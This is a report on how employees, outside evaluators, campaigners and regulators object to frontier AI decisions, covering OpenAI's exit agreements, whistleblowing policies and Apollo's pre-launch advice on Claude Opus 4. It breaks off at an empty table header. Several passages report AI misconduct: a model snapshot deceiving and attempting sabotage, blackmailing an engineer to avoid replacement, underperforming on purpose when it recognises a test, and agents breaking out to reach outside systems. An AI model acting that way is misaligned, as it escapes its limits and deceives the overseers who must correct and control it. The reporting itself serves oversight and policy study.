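# Outside critics and whistleblowers in decisions about frontier AI: access, protection and the power to object

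## Who objects to AI decisions, and what it takes to be heard

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, although laws define the term differently, by computing power or by revenue. These companies decide largely by themselves which models to train, use internally and release. Many people and institutions, from the companies' own engineers to state governments, object to particular decisions. An objection's influence depends partly on its merits and partly on the access, protection and power that the company or the law gives the objector.

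### Four decisions and the people who take them

The first decision is whether to start or continue a training run. The second is whether to use the model within the company's own operations, known as internal deployment, which often begins before the public has heard of the model. The third is whether to release it publicly. The fourth, whether to continue work, arises only after something has gone wrong.

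Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's Leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. This committee is the closest thing to an outsider in the process because its chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, though OpenAI chose him.

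In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a procedure that adds checks but keeps the same decision-makers. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before public release. The advisory group and the board committee "may" look at the reviewers' decisions.

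The fourth decision came up in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Under a rule it set for smaller alarms, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This lets some employees stop an activity that has already set off an alarm, which is a much narrower power than being able to stop a release they think unwise.

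### Five kinds of objector

Employees usually know the most about these decisions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* retells a November 2026 report by the news site Axios, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. According to the report, staff were arguing about whether to keep future models inside the company and whether to go on training new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to halt. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back releases even when this is costly. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. A current or former employee becomes a whistleblower by reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation.

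Contracted evaluators, usually called third-party evaluators, are outside organisations that a developer invites to test its models or examine its safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that they give a model questions and scenarios and study what it does. The developer can use their findings to fix problems and test again before deciding whether to release the model. A few have recently become embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with continuing access to its systems.

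Other researchers test models without an invitation, through whatever access the public has. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which scholars prepared at the request of the state's governor, found that companies' terms of service often forbid this work and that researchers risk a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise or rule that good-faith research will not lead to legal action or the loss of an account.

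Campaign groups typically have no contract with the AI company and no special access to its model, and they work through publicity, petitions and the courts. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that this pressure can work on a company even though the public can't vote it out. He says many people at these firms want to do the right thing, and executives are afraid that staff will decide they work for the villains and leave.

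Public authorities include legislators, regulators and prosecutors. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Authorities can compel an answer where the law gives them the means, while the other four kinds of objector mostly have to go to court to get one.

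### Six things an objector can have

- Access: use of the model itself. This ranges from the public chat window, through saved copies from partway through training, to employee-like access, which means roughly the tools, documents and colleagues that the developer's own staff have for similar work.
- Information that the model's behaviour will not reveal, such as training data, internal test results and incident logs. It matters more as models improve, because some can now tell a test from real use and may behave better in the test. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator, gives this as its reason for wanting to examine models' internals.
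- A channel to the people who decide. Its absence shows in odd places. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI wrote a report for the US State Department, and lab employees used the interviews to unload worries about their own companies. Its chief executive described the firm to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* as a "de-facto clearing house" for them.
- Freedom to publish. Employees may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Evaluators often face a redaction right, which lets the developer remove specified information from a report before publication. They may also need an attestation, a formal statement by the developer confirming something they learned informally. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI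 attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.
- Protection from retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or shares, or other harm imposed because someone raised a concern. The law shields only a protected disclosure, a report that qualifies by its subject, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. Many such laws cover only breaches of law, Bommasani and colleagues point out, and a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not have broken any.
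- Power to delay or stop. At its strongest this is a stop order, a binding order to halt the training, use or release of a model. Weaker forms exist. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider outside checks on whether a company follows its own safety rules, and their options run from delaying nothing to delaying certain actions until the company complies in every area. Their "minimalist" version delays nothing.

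Having one of these does not bring the next, even when everyone keeps their promises. In an invented case, Dana works for a small testing firm that a developer hires to spend two weeks with an unreleased model. She can use the model as much as she likes but cannot see the training records, so when it behaves oddly she cannot tell whether the behavior is a one-off or a pattern. If the developer gives her the records, she has her evidence, but she sends it to her contact in the partnerships team, who does not attend the release meeting. If she gets into the meeting, the chair thanks her and keeps the launch date. She would like to go public, but her contract lets the developer remove anything confidential, which includes the records. If the developer drops that clause, her report comes out the day after the launch, and next year's contract goes to another firm.

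The six can also conflict. According to Gladstone, many of the employees who confided in it had concluded that they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. Having even a poor channel therefore gave them a reason to stay quiet.

### Consultation and standing

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer and said that it would "invite feedback from the community". This is consultation, in which the company asks for comments and then decides for itself what to do with them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions no commitment to reply. The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment, so the invitation excluded two of the four decisions.

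OpenAI's formal frameworks work much the same way. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company draws on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government "where appropriate". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, provides for outside experts to inform the company's reasons for accepting a risk "as available and appropriate", and in both cases OpenAI judges what is appropriate.

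Standing is a recognised right to object and have the objection answered. In court, the word has a narrower meaning, the right to bring a particular claim. Standing would have obliged OpenAI to reply to the people who wrote to it in September, and anyone who got no reply could have complained to somebody with the authority to demand one. The company may still answer that it has considered the objection, thinks it mistaken and will go ahead, and sometimes it will be right. But it has to give reasons, and a director or a judge can hold it to them later.

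Consultation is inexpensive and quick, and a company that wants to find the flaws in its plans will learn something from it. But it works poorly when the company doesn't want to hear objections, which is also when they matter most.

### Why let objectors in

Homewood and colleagues describe a gap in knowledge between the people who carry out a company's safety rules and practically everyone else, including senior management, the board and employees on other projects. A director who relies on managers' reports may not know that a test was skipped. An outside reviewer can help close this gap. In the studies of ordinary auditing that Homewood and colleagues cite, employees did better work when they expected an audit, and some told reviewers about problems they had kept from their own bosses. Nobody has shown that AI researchers behave the same way, though it would be strange if they were completely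 different.

Companies volunteer little information. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored major developers on what they disclosed, and Bommasani and colleagues report average scores of 31% on measures to reduce risk and 15% on the effects of models in use. They compare this with the energy industry, where companies knew a good deal about the climate that they did not fully share with policymakers. They also describe outsiders as numerous, varied and independent, but they count only people with no contract as outsiders and class paid testers with the developer's other contractors. Their praise for independence therefore applies mainly to people the developer has not invited, who have the worst access.

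The timing of incidents strengthens the argument. Apollo Research contends that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in saying so, since it does the deeper, longer assessments it recommends. But the point doesn't depend on Apollo's word, because agents that escape during internal work do their damage before there is a release to review.

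Companies also have a financial reason to release, since a delay postpones revenue and a rival may get there first. Homewood and colleagues report that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already deployed. Under a rule like that, one company's reckless launch can loosen the limits for the next. An objector with no stake in the launch is well placed to notice this.

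AI developers do not always give in to commercial pressure. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI accepted significant costs and delays when it tightened security in 2026, and the company later held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, that did not yet meet its safety standards. These decisions are good evidence that a developer can hold back, but because both followed a highly publicized break-in, they are weaker evidence that it would do so without public scrutiny.

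### Why limit them

A trained model and the know-how behind it are valuable to anyone who can copy them, and each outsider given access is another route by which they could leak. Homewood and colleagues describe a case in which an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to get into the bank Capital One's cloud storage. They also cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count can't be converted into a probability without knowing how many outsiders had access, but the danger is real enough that RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts to work out which kinds of access carry which risks.

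Developers are especially worried about evaluators who work for several companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes fears at Anthropic and OpenAI that embedded staff could carry secrets to a rival, and a possible ban on their working at two labs at once. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators are useful because they give many developers access to rare expertise in studying scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people who built it. A ban on working for rivals would protect secrets, but developers would lose some of that expertise.

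Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need confidentiality, because their tests stop being valid if the developer sees the questions.

Critics can also be wrong. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, said many tests for AI scheming were anecdotal, lacked control conditions and were prone to exaggerated readings. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, went further and called the method a way "to grab headlines". Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* also gives the researchers' defence, which is that they push a model towards its worst behaviour to learn what it is capable of, not to predict what it will do. More recent tests are open to similar criticism. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is very hard to learn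 much from the results beyond the settings of the test. This is a good reason not to halt a release over one alarming result, and also not to give much weight to a clean result from the company's own testers.

An outside evaluator's mistake can do direct harm by helping to cause the danger the evaluator was hired to measure. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems from environments that an outside firm supplied. OpenAI disclosed a similar case involving the testing company Irregular. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular attributed all of its customers' disclosures to a fault in one test scenario.

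Self-interest pushes evaluators to go easy on developers, because they need to be invited back. Developers complain of the opposite bias. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

The last objection is delay, and it applies most strongly to the power to stop. Reviews require staff time and fees, which a small company may not be able to afford. OpenAI's tighter monitoring alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and its pause left a significant number of research projects waiting for secure systems. OpenAI chose to accept that expense and delay, but a critic with the power to halt a release could impose similar burdens on a company without sharing them, even on weak grounds.

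The need for secrecy is a reason to restrict access, information and publication, while the risks of error and delay are reasons to be careful about who can stop a launch. None of these is a strong reason to punish an employee who takes a concern to the board or a regulator, or to leave the concern unanswered.

Bommasani and colleagues are even more optimistic. They believe the industry is so far from any well-judged balance that it could become more open with little or no harm to security or trade secrets. That is plausible for general facts about risk, most of which competitors already know, but less so for the training records that someone in Dana's position would need.

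## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Within five months after the press exposed this practice, insiders published an open letter demanding a right to warn the public, whistleblowers complained to a federal regulator, and OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy.

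### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, in stages. Employees tend to think of vested equity as pay they have already earned. But OpenAI was a private company, so they couldn't sell their equity on a stock exchange. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that staff at many leading AI companies depend on tender offers, which are share sales that the company controls. An employee with equity worth millions on paper could therefore still need the employer's cooperation to turn any of it into cash.

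The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed what OpenAI gave these people to sign when they left. The programmer Simon Willison reposted the key passage of her story, which describes three terms:

1. The employee would not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life.
2. The employee would not acknowledge that the agreement existed.
3. An employee who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

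Companies often offer departing employees something extra, such as severance pay, in return for silence, and those who refuse are no worse off. OpenAI's exit agreements were harsher because employees who refused to sign risked losing what they had already earned. They also had to decide fairly quickly.

The ban on mentioning the agreement kept current staff from learning what they would face when they left. It also misled outsiders. They would naturally assume that a safety researcher who resigned without comment had little to complain about, and they couldn't tell whether an agreement was the reason for the silence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the number of silenced former employees in the hundreds. The title refers to the warrant canary, a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret demand for customer data. If the company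 receives one, it removes the notice, and readers can infer why. Former employees can send a similar signal. If those who are free to speak say so, readers can infer that those who stay silent may be under contract.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and the reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership, left the company in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked losing at nearly $2 million.

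Piper's story appeared on 17 May, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. In his statement, which the blog Pixel Envy reproduces in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the old exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he hadn't known about it and should have.

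Piper then published documents signed by Altman that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. He may not have read them closely. His other point, that OpenAI never took anyone's shares, is weaker than it sounds, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that works. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office found that sweeping secrecy agreements deter people from reporting even where no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

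OpenAI then promised not to cancel vested equity under any circumstances and to release former staff from agreements in which only the employee had promised not to criticise the other party. *OpenAI Fallout*, another LessWrong post, cites Bloomberg for this but doubts that everyone received the email. The release was hard for outsiders to check because anyone OpenAI had left out would still have been contractually barred from saying so.

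OpenAI was already using the exit agreements when Kokotajlo refused to sign, and it dropped them once reporters had the story, so his refusal alone did not change the policy. The company gave up a contract term, which is easier to concede than a training run or a launch.

### The four principles

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the signatories were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

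The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that the public does not, and have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell anyone else. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risks, and the company may not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay or shares.
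2. Current and former staff get a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company supports open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. The company does not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. Until then, staff should remain free to go to the public. This is a reasonable compromise, but the letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. A company and a frightened employee will probably disagree about that when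 a serious concern arises.

None of the principles would require a company to answer a concern or to delay anything because of one. The signatories wanted a channel for raising concerns, freedom to publish and protection, but left decisions about models to the companies.

The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee when the letter came out. OpenAI says it launched the hotline, called the Integrity Line, in April 2024, the month before Piper's story. But the signatories had also asked for a way to reach regulators and an independent body. Altman sat on the new committee, so an employee worried about one of his decisions would have had good reason to hesitate to raise it there.

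### Dangerous but legal

The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower laws inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity. A researcher who thought a model was too dangerous to release might have had no violation to report, because few laws in 2024 addressed how dangerous a model could be.

Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026. Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen that the company's agents might break out of a test and reach Hugging Face's systems, and had warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected the employee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees.

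Confidentiality agreements make this gap worse. They cover nearly everything an employee learns at work, and the exceptions the law requires are mainly for reports of violations. So the agreements are most likely to suppress warnings about dangers that break no law. California has since passed a law that protects some of these warnings, and a federal bill would go further.

The companies' main objection is that broader protection would expose trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills with whistleblower provisions on this ground, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, though Anthropic later backed California's law. The letter's signatories had already conceded that trade secrets deserve protection. The remaining dispute is over dangers that nobody can explain without revealing something confidential, such as how a model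 behaved in an internal test. Such cases are probably common, since a warning without details is easy to dismiss.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

One part of the dispute involved a possible breach of existing law. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that in July 2024 insiders said OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. Whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate. OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators.

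People with concerns about AI safety can complain to the SEC under Rule 21F-17, which makes it a violation merely to impose an agreement that keeps people from reporting to the commission. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. Such a complaint also avoids the weakness of ordinary whistleblower law, because the illegal act is the contract and nobody has to prove that the model was dangerous. Sayidali and colleagues report that the commission brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

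Transformer and The Information report that OpenAI removed the equity condition and, in October 2024, published its whistleblowing policy. Neither reports a finding or a penalty against the company. The complaint may have hastened the policy's publication, but it came so soon after the scandal over the exit agreements that their effects are hard to separate.

### Who publishes a policy

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with more than 35 signatories. Its founder, Karl Koch, is one of Sayidali's co-authors. AIWI found that all six companies it looked at said they had a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI had published one. One company answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch would not name it to Transformer because he was still trying to work with the company.

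The number of companies that had not published a whistleblowing policy fell to four of six in December 2025, when Anthropic published part of its own, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI's December list named Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, and in January 2026 it still named the first three.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, has tried to grade the policies' contents. The scores below, out of 10, come from its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). They predate Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's longer policy of January 2026.

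| Company | Policy published (AIWI) | Overall quality | Easy for those covered to find | Explains outside reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic | In part | 4.7 | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 4.9 | 2 | 10 |
| Meta | No | 2.2 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral | No | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

Google DeepMind has the highest overall score without having published its policy, which shows how much a grade like this can depend on what a company tells the grader. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic had no public policy at the time either, but had described its protections in the institute's survey. The survey answers in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) include statements that outsiders cannot easily check, such as that the whistleblowing team can investigate senior managers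 and hire outside experts without approval.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is 13 pages long, up from three in the 2024 version. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith and tells staff that they may go to an outside authority without informing the company first.

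OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. Someone who reports misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, can expect an acknowledgement within two business days, an investigation, and an update within 30 days. For certain complaints, including retaliation, OpenAI may follow up with the person again 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

When someone reports a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team conducts a review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are and take no further action, or it may refer the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. So an employee who thinks a launch is reckless may learn that the right people considered the risk and chose to launch. OpenAI promises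 to tell people who report anonymously when the review is over, but it does not promise to give them reasons.

A decent argument for this arrangement is that safety questions at the frontier are often matters of judgement, and a company could not function if every lost argument led to an investigation. But the employee may be objecting that the people responsible for the decision judged badly, and the review is not set up to decide whether they did.

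Of the four principles in the 2024 letter, OpenAI has moved furthest on the first, by giving up the threat to vested equity. It has partly met the second. Employees can use an anonymous line run by OpenAI's own staff and are free to approach regulators, but they cannot report to an independent organisation with technical expertise. OpenAI has moved little on the other two. Its policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

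Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The company handles other misconduct under documents it has not released. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan when AIWI reviewed the policy), or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. In July 2026 Anthropic listed two other internal channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for safety suggestions.

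An employee who reports a breach of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy can point to a written rule. But Anthropic can rewrite the rule, as it did in February 2026, and the channel for reporting breaches doesn't cover an objection that the new version is too lax.

### Whether the channels work

AIWI distinguishes between publishing a policy and publishing results, such as how many reports came in, what happened to them and how many of the people who made them later left. None of the six companies publishes results. AIWI's *AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* reports that slightly more than half of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study did. Anthropic has come closest of the six: it gave METR, an outside evaluator, some informal information about the use of its reporting channel, and has committed to monitoring and reviewing the system.

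AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that many don't know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. One person in its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had attended training on internal whistleblowing. The evidence is thin because AIWI gives no figures and people with grievances may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower charity. But even mistaken distrust matters, because staff won't raise many concerns through a channel they are afraid to use.

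Figures from American securities cases give some support to the fear. AIWI reports that three-quarters of the people who won SEC whistleblower awards had first raised the matter inside their company, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done the same. If the first figure held for all whistleblowers, those who started inside would face roughly six times the risk of retaliation that the rest did. It may well not hold, because award winners are an unusual group. Part of the gap also exists because employers can't punish whistleblowers they don't know about, but that explanation is unlikely to reassure an employee deciding whether to use the company's hotline.

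AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. The group welcomed the larger role for Compliance because the legal team, whose job is to defend the company, had run the process under the old policy. But it found no right of appeal and no binding language that would let employees enforce the ban on retaliation in court. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI advises anyone with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before using the internal channel, which seems sensible.

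Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) calls the quality scores of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but says the company undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Transformer describes one such case. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*, and Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting it. At a public event in London in 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached the subject of Meta and left the other speaker to answer.

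The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that it has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. But the restriction on Wynn-Williams is a matter of public record, and readers can see without relying on the reviewers why it might make a Meta employee somewhat sceptical of the whistleblowing policy.

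## Objections raised before a launch: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT's adult mode

Objections to a launch often come up in a tester's report or a product meeting, while the company can still change its plans. They tend to be earlier and less formal than reports of suspected problems to a company hotline. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. Over the following winter a senior OpenAI executive and a council of outside advisers opposed the company's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica.

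### What Apollo tested

Anthropic hired Apollo to look for problems its own staff might have missed. Apollo received an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a copy saved partway through training, and tested whether it could and would sabotage or deceive its developers. The tests used invented scenarios in which deception would help the model reach a goal it had been given.

Anthropic published the results in its *System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had previously studied, and sometimes kept up the deception under questioning. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, and thought the sabotage attempts it saw would probably have failed in practice. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot "either internally or externally".

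Anthropic noted that most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", that none used the kind of instructions an ordinary assistant gets, and that some details were obviously artificial, such as a firm named SocialMedia Co. The tests therefore could not show how often the model would misbehave in normal use. But Anthropic called the increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, "highly concerning". That comparison is more reliable than the absolute numbers because Apollo had also tested earlier models in artificial scenarios.

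### What Anthropic changed, and what Apollo never saw

Anthropic's own testers had seen much the same behaviour in the snapshot. The company attributed most of it to a simpler fault in how the snapshot responded to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. The snapshot followed harmful system prompts far too readily. Staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning data (examples used late in training) that contained such prompts. Restoring the data did not fully solve the problem, and they had to make several other changes to the training.

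Apollo did not test the repaired model. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no Apollo results for the final version, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists the group's assessments, mentions only an early snapshot. Anthropic relied on its own tests, including an automated audit in which one AI system plays a human and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model. The audit produced 414 transcripts from the final version. Anthropic concluded that in scenarios like Apollo's, the released model would behave roughly like other models already on the market.

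That may be right, but some of Anthropic's other findings give some reason to doubt it. The company reported that extreme acts of self-preservation were rare in the final model but more common than in earlier ones. In one contrived scenario, the model had to either accept being replaced or blackmail the engineer responsible. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when it had read that its replacement shared its values, and did so more often than earlier models. These were not Apollo's scenarios, so both of Anthropic's statements can be true. Repeating Apollo's tests was the obvious way to check, and Anthropic's reply to Apollo does not explain why nobody did.

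Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive chose the level of safeguards for the release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, oversaw the process. The required tests covered weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to work autonomously. Apollo objected to the model's tendency to deceive, which Anthropic was assessing in this detail for the first time, as a pilot. The release procedure that Anthropic describes sets no level of deception that would have delayed the launch.

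### How much the advice counted

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and disclosed Apollo's advice the same day. It also applied stricter safeguards than it had for Claude Sonnet 3.7, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone build weapons, and not because of Apollo's advice.

The case that Apollo's advice caused the repairs is fairly weak. Apollo's list dates the assessment only by the launch, so it is unclear whether the advice arrived before Anthropic's staff found the missing data. Even if it did, Anthropic had strong reasons to make the repairs without outside encouragement, because early versions of the model would help plan terrorist attacks when prompted. Apollo's findings may have made the problem harder to play down inside the company, but there is no sign that they delayed the launch.

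The conflict is also easy to exaggerate. Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo objected to, so it did not exactly overrule the advice. Internal use is less clear, because Anthropic did not say in its reply whether its staff stopped working with the snapshot.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a recommendation against its own model. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had both recently drawn criticism for late or missing safety reports. But an evaluator that depends on the developer to publish its findings is in a weak position, and contract terms can make this worse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. Under these terms, testers need written approval before they publish, and anything they learn from a non-public model is confidential. Non-public models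 include any snapshot that has not been released to the public by the proposed publication date.

Under those terms, an evaluator with a finding like Apollo's could not publish it freely even after the launch, because the public never receives the early snapshot. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the finding would be too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the model. Anthropic's contract with Apollo may have been less restrictive.

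### Testing a model just before release

An evaluator who tests a model early gives the developer time to fix problems, but the findings describe a version that customers will never use. Late testing examines a version much closer to the product, but it comes when the company least wants to hear bad news. Testing at both stages would solve most of these problems, though it would cost more and might delay the launch.

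Apollo has since tested several models closer to release. In early 2026 it tested near-final versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and in April it compared a version representative of the final GPT-5.5 with earlier ones.

Later testing does not help much if the model recognises the test. In September 2025 Apollo found that a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly aware of being evaluated and sometimes underperformed on purpose. In May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark showed this awareness at the highest rate Apollo had observed. Evaluators can decline to give a verdict, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though Apollo's list does not give the reasons. Anthropic released that model the same month, so withholding an assessment does not necessarily stop a launch either.

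It is also hard to identify causes from behavioural tests. Apollo Research could observe the early Opus 4 snapshot deceiving people, but the evidence of the missing dataset was in Anthropic's training records. Apollo now argues that outsiders should review training runs as well as models, and publish only their conclusions to protect the developer's secrets. It concedes that developers understand their own training much better than outsiders do. Still, a reviewer with access to the records could have checked Anthropic's explanation, which readers of the system card have to take on trust.

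OpenAI has tried something slightly different with gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and modify. Its staff trained the models to be dangerous in order to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with them. Outside reviewers then spent several weeks examining the method and recommending changes. OpenAI adopted some of the recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. This comes close to giving the reviewers standing, but OpenAI answered them voluntarily, and they were asked to assess an experiment, not whether to release the models.

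### The plan for an adult mode

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon relax its restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the announcement surprised many OpenAI employees and executives. The company had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI only hours earlier. After critics complained, Altman replied in a post that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025) and compared the plan to age limits on films.

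Most of what outsiders know about the argument inside the company comes from the Journal and the Financial Times, both of which relied partly on unnamed sources. Their reports give this sequence:

| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
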